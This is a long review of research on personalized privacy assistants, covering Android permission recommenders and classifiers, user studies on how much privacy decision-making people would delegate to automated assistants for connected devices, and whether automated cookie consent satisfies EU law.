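Liu and colleagues stress that users changed few recommended settings despite daily nudges meant to overcome inertia. But the nudges pushed people towards denying access, and every recommendation was to deny it, so users who kept the recommended settings were doing what the nudges encouraged. The nudges would have been a much harder test of recommendations to allow access, but the assistant made none, apart from advising 13 people to change nothing.

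A more balanced message would also have told people what they lost by denying a permission, for example that a shopping app could no longer find nearby stores. Without that information, users had to discover the losses themselves, and six days is a short time to do so, especially with apps that people open once a month. Among users who explained why they had allowed a permission again, two wanted a feature that needed it and two said the app hadn't worked as expected. Four said they were fine with the app having access, which suggests that the original denial had been a mistake or that they had changed their minds.

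The acceptance rate is therefore better evidence of agreement than the reversal rate, even though trust probably inflated it. Researchers could distinguish agreement from trust and inertia by adding a few random denials to each list, avoiding any that would break an app. If people accepted and kept these about as often as the personalized ones, trust and inertia would explain most of the result, but if they rejected most of them, the case for agreement would be strong. Minkus and Memon had already used a similar design for Facebook settings, giving half of their participants recommendations that ignored their answers.

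The question matters in practice because an assistant may learn from the settings its users keep. Sadeh and colleagues describe a version that assumes people are comfortable with a denial if they leave it in place long enough. If they kept it out of inertia, the assistant would treat its own mistake as evidence that it was right, and would recommend the same denial to the next user with more confidence.

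### Young men with rooted phones

The people in the trial resembled those in the training study, who were mostly young men. Liu and colleagues recruited both groups in the same way to test the profiles on the kind of people whose settings had produced them. This is a reasonable first test, but it makes suitable settings easier for the assistant to recommend. The researchers accept that the profiles probably don't apply directly to other people, but argue that the method would work for another population if someone collected new settings from it.

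It's unclear how the results would change with a more typical group. People who root their phones know how to find a setting and turn it back on, so their low reversal rate may be more meaningful than the same rate among less experienced users. Less experienced users might accept more recommendations because they feel less able to judge them, and reverse fewer because they don't realize that a denied permission broke their app. Acceptance would then rise and reversals would fall even if the recommendations were worse.

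Inverardi and colleagues criticize the published trial for leaving age, gender and education out of its statistical analysis, and for not comparing the assistant with other privacy tools. But the training study had so few women that an analysis by gender would have had little chance of detecting a difference.

### The app released in 2017

In May 2017, the Carnegie Mellon team released the assistant to the public as an Android app called Privacy Assistant, according to Campus Technology's *CMU Researchers Roll Out Machine Learning App to Manage App Privacy Settings* (2017). As in the trial, users answered a few questions and the app then recommended settings.

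The released app differed from the tested one in ways that affect how well the trial's results apply to it. Campus Technology reports that the researchers were still considering whether to add nudges. Without nudges, users had no regular reason to look at their settings again, so their reversal rate may have differed from the trial's. *A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions*, an undated project poster by Liu, Andersen and colleagues, reports that the app also sent recommendations when people installed new apps. In the trial, users received a single list on the third day.

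Sadeh and colleagues also describe how the assistant could learn when a user rejects a recommendation. It might ask whether they feel the same way about all apps of that kind, or about that permission in every app, and then update their personal profile. This could correct some of the errors that come from assigning people to a profile after five questions, but the trial didn't test it.

Few people could have used the app because, according to the poster, it worked only on rooted phones with Android 5 at the time. Google had already replaced that version twice by May 2017. Android doesn't let an ordinary app change the permissions of other apps, so the assistant needed the access that rooting provides. In their draft, Liu and colleagues suggested that Google or Apple could build a similar assistant into their systems. Those companies control the permission settings and could learn from far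 more than 84 people.

The team moved on to other subjects. In July 2020, the Personalized Privacy Assistant Project announced papers on topics such as people's attitudes to video analytics. The latest entry in its news feed, from January 2021, is about Opt-Out Easy, a tool that helps people find the opt-out links in websites' privacy policies. Smullen and colleagues returned to app permissions in 2020, but they built their profiles from a survey instead of the settings of people who had used the app.

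## Judging each data request in its context

The assistants in the earlier studies choose one setting for each app and permission, and the phone then applies it to every later request. In 2017, Wijesekera and colleagues instead proposed a classifier that makes a new prediction each time an app requests data.

### One question a day

The researchers worked with PhoneLab, a panel of more than 200 people with identical Android phones that researchers can update remotely. In February and March 2016, 203 of them installed a modified version of Android that recorded what their apps requested. The analysis covers the 131 who used it for more than 20 days (32 on average).

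These people were more typical than the owners of rooted phones in earlier studies. The 53 who completed a final survey were aged 20 to 72, more than half were women, and only 21% had a qualification in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

About once a day, the phone showed a prompt that described a request an app had just made and asked whether the participant would have allowed it, given the choice. The software mostly picked common combinations of app, permission and visibility, and asked about each one at most three times. An app counted as visible if it was on the screen or the user had another sign that it was running, such as a notification. The prompt made clear that the answer would have no effect.

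Participants wanted to deny 60% of the requests they judged, and 95% of participants denied at least one. The names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location, accounted for 55% of the prompts. Another 21% were about location itself and 17% about reading text messages. The study didn't cover contacts, the camera or the microphone.

### What the classifier uses

Wijesekera and colleagues started with about 16,000 possible features and kept a short list of three kinds:

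- **The circumstances of the request:** the permission, the time of day and whether the app is visible.
- **The user's past answers:** how often they denied this permission to this app when it was equally visible, and how often they denied it while the same app was in the foreground, meaning the one they were using.
- **The user's habits:** for example, how they lock the screen, how long they spend on calls and how many of the websites they visit use a secure connection. The researchers suspected that people who lock their phones by hand care more about privacy than those who let the screen time out.

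The requesting app's name didn't improve predictions, although it still affects them through the past answers. The researchers explain this with contextual integrity, since an app's visibility is a clue to its role.

The classifier estimates how likely the user is to allow the request. If either answer has a probability above 60%, the phone acts on it. Otherwise, it asks. The table shows how this could work for Marta's map app, with invented probabilities:

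| When the map app requests her location | Her past answers | Chance she would allow it | What the phone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 p.m., map on the screen | Always allowed it with the map open | 95% | Allows |
| 2 a.m., map running unseen | Denied it twice when the map was out of sight | 10% | Denies |
| 6 p.m., map out of sight while she orders a taxi | Denied it to the unseen map, but allowed location while using the taxi app | 55% | Asks |

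Under ask on first use, a single "allow" on her first trip would have covered all three requests.

But visibility is only a rough guide to purpose. If an advertising library inside the map app reads Marta's location during her trip, the classifier will probably allow it because the app is visible. If she has asked the app to show her sister that she is getting home safely, the app may request her location from the background, and the classifier could block the request.

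### Which accuracy belongs to which method

The table compares the methods by median accuracy, so half of the participants had higher accuracy and half had lower. The row for always denying is calculated from the row for always allowing.

| Method | Prompts per person | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow, as with install-time permissions | 0 | 25% |
| Always deny | 0 | 75% |
| Classifier using circumstances and habits, with no answers from the user | 0 | 75% |
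| Ask once when an app is visible and once when it isn't, then reuse those two answers for all apps | 2 | 81% |
| Ask on first use | 12 | 85% |
| Classifier using circumstances and past answers, trained on a random selection of answers | 24 | 92.2% |
| The same classifier, trained on other people's answers and the user's first answer for each combination | 12 | 96.8% |

The 25% for install-time permissions means that the typical participant would have allowed a quarter of the requests, although participants would have allowed 40% when all their answers are counted together. To estimate the accuracy of ask on first use, the researchers treated each person's first answer for each combination of app and permission as permanent and checked it against their later answers.

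They consider this estimate generous. In their earlier research, 79% of first requests revealed nothing sensitive, because the app may only be checking, for example, whether the phone has GPS. On a real phone, the prompt can therefore appear long before the app reads any data, when the user has little idea what the request is for.

The best result was 96.8%, the figure in the paper's abstract. In an earlier draft, the figure is 95% in the introduction but 96.8% elsewhere. Some people needed fewer than 12 prompts, and reaching full accuracy took nine on average.

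The 96.8% figure may be slightly too high. It covers only answers that people gave after their last training prompt, while the figure for ask on first use covers all repeated answers. The paper also doesn't make clear whether a person's past denial rate excluded the answer being predicted. Participants saw only 2.28 prompts per combination on average, so including that answer would have revealed much of it to the classifier. Another version, which updated the denial rates as answers came in, was 93.8% accurate on the last fifth of the data, which is somewhat reassuring.

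The evidence that habits reveal preferences is much weaker. Wijesekera and colleagues' classifier with habits was 75% accurate, no better than always denying requests. They present that accuracy as three times better than install-time permissions, and suggest that phones could learn preferences without asking users anything. In another test, adding habits to the circumstances of the request raised accuracy only from 83.7% to 83.9%, and the best classifier didn't use habits.

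### People who always give the same answer

The researchers found two kinds of participants. "Defaulters", 53% of the total, allowed or denied more than about 90% of requests whatever the circumstances. The other 47%, the "Contextuals", gave more varied answers and were more likely to allow requests from visible apps.

This split makes the overall medians hard to interpret. If a method works very well for the Defaulters, who are more than half of the sample, the median will be high even if the method works badly for everyone else. The split also explains how two questions in total could give an accuracy of 81%.

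| Method | Defaulters | Contextuals |
|---|---|---|
| Always deny | 94% | 56% |
| Ask on first use | 93% | 64% |
| Classifier after 12 prompts | Nearly 100% | About 80% |

The 80% is calculated from the paper's statement that the classifier made 43% fewer errors than ask on first use for this group. It measures the contribution of context better than the 96.8% does, because a single fixed answer would serve Defaulters nearly as well. The improvement from 64% to 80% is substantial, but the classifier still gets one in five requests wrong for the people it was meant to help.

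For ten people, all of them Contextuals, some predictions fell below the confidence threshold even after 12 prompts. The median accuracy for these ten was only 60%. They may have answered at random or based their answers on things a phone can't detect.

### Separate decisions or stable settings

Wijesekera and colleagues object to assistants based on privacy profiles for several reasons. One is that Liu and colleagues learned from unusual samples, and PhoneLab does improve on those.

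They also object that the LBE study discarded changes of mind, which in their view reflect genuine preferences that depend on the situation. In their own study, 79% of participants departed from a first answer at least once. Few LBE users switched a setting back and forth, but a single switch didn't let them allow access only while they were using the app.

They object that asking users about 10% of decisions would mean a prompt every three minutes. That estimate comes from *Android Permissions Remystified*, a 2015 field study of 36 people by some of the same researchers, which recorded a sensitive request about every 15 seconds.

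This problem is more realistic for a system that judges every request than for the LBE proposal. For the ten people who were hard to predict, about 18% of predictions fell below the threshold, which at the same rate would mean a prompt every minute and a half. Wijesekera and colleagues accept that this would be impractical and suggest limiting the number of prompts for such people or going back to asking on first use.

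Profiles also produce a list of settings that a person can read, understand and correct, which is an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. If Marta sees in her settings that her map app can never use her location, she knows that her phone will block its request tonight. With a classifier, she would have to work out why it allowed one request and blocked another. An app could also try to time its requests for when the classifier is likely to allow them. The researchers found no clear evidence that this would work, but they didn't test it thoroughly.

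A fixed setting can also take some context into account. Android 10 lets users allow location access only while an app is in use, which would handle both Marta's trip and the 2 a.m. request without any prediction. Android 11 added one-time permissions. A classifier would still be useful for people whose answers depend on more than whether the app is in use, but these settings would be harder to improve on than the old choice between "allow" and "deny".

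### When the phone really blocked the data

The 2017 study treated answers to hypothetical questions as correct, even though denying a request had no downside for participants. Wijesekera and colleagues expected that many of those who denied everything would become more selective if apps stopped working. The prompts also didn't explain what the data was for. Some participants may not have known that a list of Wi-Fi networks can reveal their location, so their answers weren't necessarily choices they would stand by if they knew.

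In the next study, *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018) built the classifier into Android and gave people phones to use as their own for a week, so the choices were real. They recruited participants on Craigslist without mentioning privacy. Technical problems ruined the data from 14 of the 20 people in the pilot, and the final sample was 37.

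The classifier started with what it had learned from the 131 people in the first study. Participants answered up to four prompts a day. The first 12 answers trained the classifier, and later ones tested it. It used the permission, the app's visibility and the user's past answers, but not their habits. The researchers also dropped the time of day because the full version had slowed the phones.

When the phone denied a request, it usually gave the app harmless fake data so that the app would keep running. An app that requested microphone access, for example, received a recording of whale song. The phone didn't generate fake phone numbers or device IDs, because they might have belonged to someone else.

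Participants denied 24% of requests, compared with 60% in the first study. The researchers attribute the drop to the risk of losing features. The new prompts also covered 17 permissions and weren't mostly about Wi-Fi networks, which may have contributed. In *Effect of User Expectation on Mobile App Privacy*, another study with real consequences, Mendes, Brandão and colleagues report that 93 people in Portugal denied 34% of requests. The 60% figure therefore probably overstates how much people would block in practice.

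The abstract of the 2018 paper reports a 75% reduction in errors, but the classifier on the phones didn't achieve this:

| Method | People | Median accuracy | F1 score for "allow" | F1 score for "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask on first use | 37 | 80% | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Classifier on the phone | 31 | 90.2% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Classifier run later on a computer | 37 | 94.7% | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The classifier that made decisions halved the errors. The 75% reduction comes from a later analysis of the same answers on a computer. Wijesekera and colleagues blame the gap on how they set up training on the phone and expect they could fix it.

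The F1 scores are less encouraging than the accuracy. Participants allowed about 74% of requests in the test phase, so a program that always allowed would have had an F1 score of about 0.85 for "allow", slightly above that of the classifier on the phone. The classifier scored 0.50 for "deny", which could mean that half of its denials were wanted and that it denied half of the requests people wanted denied. Although it was built mainly to protect data, its score for "deny" was only a little better than that of ask on first use.

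Participants had few complaints about the prompts. Three of the 37 found them annoying, and 14% wanted to know why apps requested the data. Another 14% still felt helpless because they thought apps would get their data anyway. Denials rose from 20% in the training phase to 26% in the test phase, so people didn't seem to regret blocking data.

The classifier denied more than 2,000 requests per person per day, but apps rarely failed as a result. Two phones produced 99% of the recorded errors from denials, and the others averaged about three a day. Nearly all the errors involved the phone's identity, for which the system supplied no fake data.

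Correcting the classifier was harder. The phone had a screen that listed its recent decisions and let users set fixed rules for an app: always, only when in use, or never. When asked to limit an app's access to location, all but two participants managed it, and they rated the task very easy. But only 15 people opened the screen during the week. When an app crashed, most people restarted the app or the phone, and few thought to check whether the classifier had blocked something.

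This supports the case for stable settings, since people understood the fixed rules but didn't connect a crash with an automatic decision. But ask-on-first-use was also confusing. Eleven participants didn't know that their answer to an ordinary Android prompt would apply to later requests.

### Expected and unexpected requests

Contextual integrity suggests that people's expectations should matter more than whether an app is visible. Mendes and colleagues tested this by asking participants whether they had expected each request, given what they were doing with the phone. Almost half of the requests were unexpected. Participants allowed 90% of the expected ones, and the correlation between expecting a request and allowing it was 0.57.

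The correlation between an app's visibility and users allowing its request was only 0.065. Visibility may matter a lot to some people and little to others, which would weaken the overall correlation. Still, the result suggests that visibility, the cue Wijesekera and colleagues relied on, is a poor substitute for users' expectations, which a phone can't observe without asking them.

The study also gives a more realistic estimate of how often people see prompts under ask-on-first-use. After a median of 64 prompts in the first week, Android 9 would still have allowed requests that participants denied, 15% of the time. The 12 prompts in the 2017 study covered only the combinations that came up when participants answered roughly one question a day. A classifier might also need more than 12 answers to handle all the requests on a real phone.

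### A separate model for each person

In *SmarPer* (2017), Olejnik, Dacosta and colleagues trained a separate model for each user instead of starting with other people's answers. Their 41 participants, mostly students, made 8,521 decisions over at least ten days. These decisions took effect, but the researchers tested the predictions afterwards, so the models never made a choice for a participant.

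Participants could allow a request, deny it or choose a middle option that gave the app less detailed data. For location, the app received the center of a 10-kilometer square, which is usually enough for a weather forecast. Participants chose the middle option 27% of the time.

The personal models matched 80% of decisions. Always predicting each person's most common answer matched 70%, and the fixed settings people chose at the end of the study matched 61%. The results aren't directly comparable with those of Wijesekera and colleagues because this study had three possible answers. In this test, a single model trained on everyone's data did worse than most of the personal models.

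The 61% is striking because people were choosing settings for apps they had just spent days making decisions about. Perhaps no fixed setting could represent what they wanted. But some people may have changed their minds or thought more carefully in the survey. In that case, the fixed settings could reflect what they would endorse better than their earlier answers did. Olejnik and colleagues say that their system imitates users, so if someone makes poor privacy decisions, it will make them too.

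### When one mistake is worse than the other

Accuracy counts a wrong "allow" and a wrong "deny" equally. Wijesekera and colleagues think a wrong "allow" is usually worse, because a user can grant access later but can't take back data that an app has already sent. They estimate that ask on first use would wrongly allow 10% of requests, compared with 4.2% for the classifier trained on 24 prompts. In the 2018 study, most of the classifier's errors on the phone were wrong "allows".

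A wrong denial can do more harm than a wrong "allow", though. If the 2018 system had wrongly blocked a voice recorder during an interview, the user would have recorded whale song instead of the interview, with no way to recover it. A wrong "allow" may do little additional harm if the app has already read the same location many times. Frequent wrong denials could also lead people to allow everything to keep their apps working.

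An assistant could take these costs into account. Let p be the probability that the user would allow a request, V the cost of a wrong "allow", F the cost of a wrong "deny" and A the cost of interrupting the user. The expected costs are:

allow: (1 − p) × V

deny: p × F

ask: A

The assistant picks the option with the least expected harm. Suppose a wrong "allow" (V = 3) is three times as bad as a wrong "deny" (F = 1), and a prompt (A = 0.5) is half as bad as a wrong "deny". Let p be the chance that the user would allow the request. The assistant should then deny if p is below 50%, ask if it is between 50% and about 83%, and allow if it is higher. With the 2017 study's 60% threshold, the assistant asks when p is between 40% and 60%, which treats both mistakes as equally bad. If Marta had a 70% chance of allowing a request, the assistant would allow it under the 2017 threshold but ask her under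 the unequal weights.

A middle option, such as sharing less detailed data, can make mistakes less serious. The personal models built by Olejnik and colleagues fully allowed a request that the user would have denied in only 0.6% of cases, compared with 7.1% for people's own fixed settings. Most of the models' errors involved the middle option. The researchers also propose letting users say which kind of mistake they would rather risk, but they haven't tested whether people can answer that usefully. The answer may depend on the data, since someone might accept a few extra location readings but not even one unwanted look at their text messages.

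## How much people want an assistant to decide alone

Marta can open the settings on her own phone, but a friend's smart speaker or the cameras in a mall belong to other people, and she may not know they are there. An assistant for such connected devices, known as the Internet of Things, has to find them before it can help her. It may also face far more requests than she could answer, so researchers have asked people how many of these decisions they would hand over.

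### Finding a camera and passing on a choice

Carnegie Mellon University's *Personalized Privacy Assistants for Big Data & the Internet of Things* (2021) describes the university's IoT Assistant, a phone app that shows people which devices nearby collect data. The app reads from a public database where owners describe their devices. The owner of a camera, for example, enters where it is, what it records and why, how long they keep the data, and what choices they offer. Volunteers can describe other people's devices too, marking details they don't know as "unspecified".

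When Marta comes within a set distance of the camera, the app shows it as a pin on a map and can notify her. If the owner lets visitors opt out of face recognition, the app shows her that option and connects her to the owner's system, where she usually has to log in. Some owners take requests by email. Either way, the owner has to carry out her request.

By 2021, the database held more than 100,000 descriptions. More than 15,000 people downloaded the app in its first week. Carnegie Mellon doesn't report how many of the devices offered a choice or how many people used that choice. The app can't find a device that nobody has described, and if a camera has no opt-out, even an assistant that decides alone can only warn the user about it. Such an assistant would also need a way around the separate logins.

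### Four levels of autonomy

Suppose the mall's camera recognizes faces unless visitors opt out, and the assistant predicts that Marta would want to.

| Level | What the assistant does | Result if Marta does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Tells her about the camera and the opt-out | The camera recognizes her |
| Recommend | Also suggests that she opt out | The camera recognizes her |
| Decide with the option to override | Opts her out and gives her a way to see and change this | She is opted out |
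| Decide silently | Opts her out without telling her or offering a way to review it | She is opted out and doesn't know |

The largest step is from recommending to deciding, because the assistant's answer then takes effect even if the user ignores it. An override makes this less risky, but it can come too late. If the assistant wrongly lets a mall camera identify a user, she can stop it from happening again, but the mall already knows she was there.

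The IoT Assistant notifies users, while the phone assistant in the 2016 field trial gave them recommendations. That year, Carnegie Mellon University suggested that an assistant might eventually prove trustworthy enough to make many privacy decisions automatically.

### Seventeen interviews in Pittsburgh

In a 2020 study, Colnago and colleagues interviewed 17 people from the Pittsburgh area about three hypothetical assistants: one that would notify users, one that would make recommendations, and one that would decide for them. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the participants were 22 to 68 years old, 13 had some higher education, and four worked or studied in fields related to technology or security.

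Eleven people liked the idea of being notified, though nearly all of them also wanted to control the data collection. They worried about getting too many messages and suggested hearing only about new or unexpected devices, or not hearing about devices in places they trusted.

Most participants also liked recommendations. The researchers had imagined basing these on a person's own preferences, as most phone assistants do, but participants preferred advice from outside, and six suggested authorities with no stake in the data. This makes sense if, like Marta, they suspect that some of their past choices were oversights.

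About a third didn't want an assistant to decide for them. Five people were unwilling to give up control, and three doubted that software could predict their choices. One of the three said they might make the same choice nine times out of ten but have a very good reason to choose differently the tenth time.

The other two-thirds saw benefits in an assistant that made decisions for them, mainly convenience. One person rejected notifications as overwhelming but would have considered owning an assistant that decided. So people don't always like an assistant less when it is more independent. Participants considered it essential that they could check and correct the decisions, so their approval doesn't cover an assistant that decides without telling them.

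Interviews with 17 people are good for finding reasons but not for estimating how common those reasons are, since "a third" here means five or six people.

### Sorting people by knowledge and motivation

In *Decide Yourself or Delegate*, Marky, Stöver and colleagues (2024) asked 1,126 people about the same three levels in an online survey. They also examined whether an assistant could use privacy profiles to determine how much to involve each user. Their profiles describe how much people know about protecting their privacy and how motivated they are to do it, rather than which permissions they allow.

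The researchers started with five types from earlier research, including the "fundamentalist", who has high knowledge and high motivation, and the "lazy expert", who has high knowledge and low motivation. When they asked 67 people to rate their own knowledge and motivation as low, medium or high, 27 fitted none of the five. They added four types to fill the gaps and chose nine survey questions to tell all nine types apart.

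To assign a person to a profile, they measured how far the person's answers were from the profile's average answers:

d² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of the person's nine answers, m is the list of average answers for the profile, and S describes how much the answers vary within the profile and how they vary together. If nearly everyone in a profile gives the same answer to a question, a different answer adds a lot to the person's distance from that profile. The person gets the profile with the smallest distance.

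The values of m and S came from a test with 200 people, an average of about 22 per profile. That is very few people for estimating S, which contains 45 separate numbers for each profile. One profile had only four people, so the researchers couldn't calculate its distances and dropped it.

In that test, which still used a simpler distance measure, people read a description of their assigned profile and rated how well it fitted them. The average rating was 3.83 out of 5, but 30% of people gave 3 or less. The researchers didn't show anyone a randomly chosen profile for comparison, and several descriptions contain statements that most people would agree with, such as that privacy is important to them.

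### From five requests a day to a hundred

In the main survey, participants saw mock-ups of the three assistants and ranked them. The assistant that made recommendations was the first choice of 41%, the one that sent notifications of 35%, and the one that made decisions of 23%. The deciding assistant was ranked last by 58%. The most common objection, from 211 people, was that they wanted to make conscious decisions themselves. Another 51 said they didn't trust AI.

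They then ranked the assistants again in 18 scenarios, which combined two places (their own home or another household), three kinds of data (biometric data such as video and audio, consumer behavior, and whether someone was present) and three daily request counts. They also said whether they would allow the data collection.

| Requests per day | Ranked the deciding assistant first | Would allow the data collection |
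|---|---|---|
| 5 | About a third | 46% |
| 25 | 49% | 42% |
| 100 | 61% | 37% |

The number of requests most strongly influenced which assistant people wanted. According to the paper's abstract, participants "exclusively preferred" an assistant that decides for them when there were many requests, but 39% ranked a different assistant first even at 100 requests a day.

The kind of data made no clear difference to which assistant people preferred, but it strongly affected whether they allowed the data to be collected. They allowed 25% of requests for biometric data, compared with 45% for consumer behavior.

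Location affected both how much people wanted the assistant to decide alone and how many requests they allowed. In another household, they preferred recommendations to automatic decisions and allowed only 36% of requests, compared with 47% at home. These results from Marky and colleagues suggest that people want more control in someone else's home than in their own, perhaps because they know the devices in their own home and chose most of them. Marky and colleagues nevertheless advise giving users the most control at home, because they consider it the more sensitive place.

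Profiles mattered most when there were few requests. At five a day, fundamentalists and "experts" (high knowledge, medium motivation) preferred notifications. In almost every scenario, the "marginally concerned" (low knowledge and motivation) and the lazy experts preferred an assistant that decides alone. At 25 or more requests a day at home, this was the most popular choice in every profile for biometric data and consumer behavior. An assistant could probably learn more about how much to involve a user by counting requests than by asking nine questions.

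It is less clear why the number of requests matters so much. An assistant that is right 90% of the time would make one mistake every two days if it handled five requests a day, and ten mistakes a day if it handled a hundred. Prompts and mistakes both increase twentyfold, so people would have no reason to change their preference if every prompt were equally annoying and every mistake equally harmful. They must find the hundredth prompt much worse than the fifth, or expect to answer it carelessly.

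The survey also made delegation look more necessary than it may be. Participants had to choose between three assistants, none of which could prompt once and save the answer. A hundred requests a day could easily come from a few devices repeating the same requests. Marky and colleagues recommend adding a way to save answers, but they didn't test how many people would still want an assistant to decide for them if that feature were available.

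The participants were also young (27 on average) and mostly men. Because 58% had never heard of the Internet of Things before the survey, many were imagining an unfamiliar assistant for devices they had hardly thought about.

### Few people in the middle

In *Investigating How Users Imagine Their Personal Privacy Assistant*, Stöver, Hahn and colleagues (2023) asked 636 people in Germany to design an assistant for phone apps. Participants chose its degree of automation on a slider from 1, where the assistant involves the user in every decision, to 101, where it works unnoticed in the background.

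The average was 54, but this describes few participants well. The researchers saw two groups in the answers and split them at the middle of the slider. The 277 people below 51 averaged 23.5, and the 344 at 51 or above averaged 78.5. Answers spread evenly along the slider would have produced similar averages, about 26 and 76, so the figures are better evidence of wide disagreement than of two distinct types of people. Age, privacy concerns, knowledge, motivation and interest in technology together explained only about a tenth of the variation.

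So a middle setting would suit few people. An assistant can't easily guess the right level from a user's characteristics, so it would do better to ask. Romare and colleagues have a six-question test for sorting users of connected devices into their three groups, but a single question about how often someone wants to be asked might be enough.

People may also want different levels of automation for different decisions. In 12 interviews that preceded the German survey, participants were more willing to automate recurring or urgent decisions and wanted more involvement in important ones. They would also accept more automation after the assistant had learned their preferences. Only 7% of survey respondents wanted the assistant to learn from their existing settings, while 34% preferred to answer questions. Some interviewees said their past behavior didn't necessarily reflect their wishes.

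### Who runs the assistant

An assistant that decides alone gives a lot of power to whoever operates it. If the maker of a smart speaker also ran Marta's assistant, the company could let the speaker record her without telling her. If the assistant only made recommendations, she would at least see the suggestion and could refuse.

When Stöver and colleagues asked who should provide the assistant, 28% chose a national hackers' association, 27% a national university and 0.3% Facebook. Participants judged providers mainly by trustworthiness and competence, and some asked whether the provider made money from user data.

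In *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025) found that participants had different doubts about each kind of provider. They held one discussion group with 11 experts, mostly legal scholars, and four with a total of 26 potential users from a Dutch law faculty. All the groups distrusted large technology companies because of past privacy violations. The users thought that a large company might buy a start-up and that a charity would depend on its funders.

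The experts mostly preferred a public body, but people in every group worried that a government might use the assistant for surveillance or impose its own idea of what was good for them. After discussing this, some users concluded that a private company under European supervision was the most realistic choice, because it would have the money and the incentive to keep improving the product.

The groups also disagreed about payment. The experts wanted the service to be free, like public healthcare, but worried that a "free" commercial assistant might make money from advertising or users' data. Many users preferred a paid version, suggesting prices from €0.99 to €15 a month. Others wouldn't pay because they had never been harmed by managing their privacy themselves.

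Even an honest provider would hold sensitive information, such as a user's preferences and perhaps a record of the devices they had passed. An assistant that only notifies needs much less information about its user, which is one reason the privacy fundamentalists in the study by Marky and colleagues liked it. Open code and outside audits would help, but most users would still have to trust whoever checked the code.

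### Fatigue, control and unnoticed mistakes

Supporters of automation argue that people already fail to make most of these choices, because they don't notice the camera or they tap whatever closes the message. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study also expected an assistant to resist manipulative designs better than a tired person would. In the supporters' view, if Marta refuses to delegate, the camera's owner decides for her by setting the default.

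Opponents can reply that this is a reason to show fewer prompts, for example by remembering answers or grouping messages. That would help with the friend's speaker, which Marta encounters every week, but it would help less in an unfamiliar city where every camera is new.

Some people want to be notified every time they encounter data collection. In a ten-day study reported by Carnegie Mellon University, an app asked participants about possible uses of face recognition at the places they were visiting. Even for ordinary security cameras, 60% wanted a notification at least the first time they encountered them at a place, and over 35% wanted one every time. Participants never actually received that many notifications, and some would probably have changed their minds if they had.

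Researchers at Carnegie Mellon propose a compromise in which the assistant acts automatically where a user has firm preferences and asks about the rest. This depends on knowing which preferences are firm. The researchers sorted participants into six profiles and assigned a profile an answer for a particular use of face recognition if at least two-thirds of its members agreed. That answer could be wrong for up to a third of them. The researchers intended these answers as recommendations that a user can reject, and the two-thirds threshold would be much too low for an assistant that decided alone.

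Mistakes can also go unnoticed, since nothing visible happens if an assistant wrongly lets a mall analyze Marta's face. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study wanted regular reports and logs to catch such errors. But a log of a hundred decisions a day is nearly as tiring to read as a hundred prompts. A short report on the least certain or most sensitive decisions would be more useful, although it would miss mistakes the assistant made with confidence.

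The users in these groups also said that an assistant shouldn't decide anything without their approval, but they valued it mainly for saving time. An assistant can satisfy both wishes only if one approval covers many decisions. The experts worried that people might eventually depend on assistants so heavily that doing without one would no longer be a realistic choice.

### What people did when software decided

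People gave all these answers about assistants they had only imagined. The best evidence of how people use a real one comes from the 2018 study by Wijesekera and colleagues, in which a classifier made decisions on people's phones. Only 15 of 37 people opened the screen for reviewing and overriding those decisions.

Colnago's participants had called such a feature essential, but most people who had one never looked at it. They may have been satisfied, or they may have forgotten that the software was making decisions, since few thought of it even when an app crashed. An assistant that lets users override its decisions can therefore end up making them without many users noticing.

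Hardly anyone in the same study found its daily prompts annoying, which suggests that people can put up with a few questions. This fits the survey by Marky and colleagues, in which people had no clear preference for automation at five requests a day. There is no similar check on what people would do at a hundred requests a day.

In the 2016 phone trial, people accepted most of the assistant's recommendations, but they confirmed the list themselves, so the trial doesn't show that they would have let the assistant act alone. For connected devices, researchers could randomly assign people to different levels of autonomy for a few months, using real cameras and speakers whose owners had agreed to honour the participants' choices. They could then show each participant a sample of the decisions, explain what each decision had allowed, and ask which ones they wanted to keep. If people whose assistant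 decided for them kept as many decisions as people who had answered every prompt, they would have lost little by delegating.

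## Whether software can give consent under privacy law

Marta opens an online shop, and a banner asks if the shop may use analytics cookies to see how visitors use its pages. Her assistant predicts that she would accept and clicks "Accept" before she notices the banner. Even if the prediction is right, the shop probably doesn't have her consent under EU law.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies use personal data only on one of six legal grounds, one of which is consent. A second law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires consent for cookies that a website doesn't need in order to work. Morel and Fischer-Hübner (2023), in *Automating privacy decisions*, and Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner (2025), in *AI-driven Personalized Privacy Assistants*, set out the conditions that consent has to meet:

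- **Freely given:** the person has a real choice and suffers no penalty for refusing.
- **Specific:** the person can answer separately for each purpose.
- **Informed:** the person knows, among other things, who wants the data, what for, and that they can change their mind.
- **Unambiguous:** the person makes a statement or takes a clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count.
- **Withdrawable:** the person can take consent back at any time, as easily as they gave it.

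### Three ways to click "Accept"

An assistant could click "Accept" for three reasons. Marta may already have said yes to this shop's analytics cookies, and the assistant is only passing on her answer. She may have set a general rule, such as "accept analytics cookies everywhere and refuse advertising cookies". Or she may have said nothing, and the assistant is acting on a prediction.

| Condition | Passing on her choice | Applying her rule | Acting on a prediction |
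|---|---|---|---|
| Freely given | Yes, if the shop doesn't penalize refusal | Same | No, because she made no choice |
| Specific | Yes | Yes for the purpose, but the rule names no company | No |
| Informed | Yes, if she knew who wanted the data and why | Doubtful, since she may never have heard of the shop | No |
| Unambiguous | Yes | Arguable, since setting the rule was a clear action | No |
| Withdrawable | Yes, if the software keeps a record | Yes, if changing the rule also cancels earlier consents | Only if she finds out |

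The general rule is the hardest case. If Marta set it in March and the shop opened in June, she can't have known who would be collecting her data. She could limit the rule to companies she has picked from a list, but then the software does little more than pass on her choices.

Even an accurate prediction that Marta would agree doesn't count as consent, because the law requires her to do something to show that she agrees. Morel and Fischer-Hübner call the lawfulness of fully automated consent in the EU "highly questionable", and the 2025 review concludes that consent can't be fully automated. The requirements are stricter for sensitive data, such as health information, for which the person has to give an express statement of consent.

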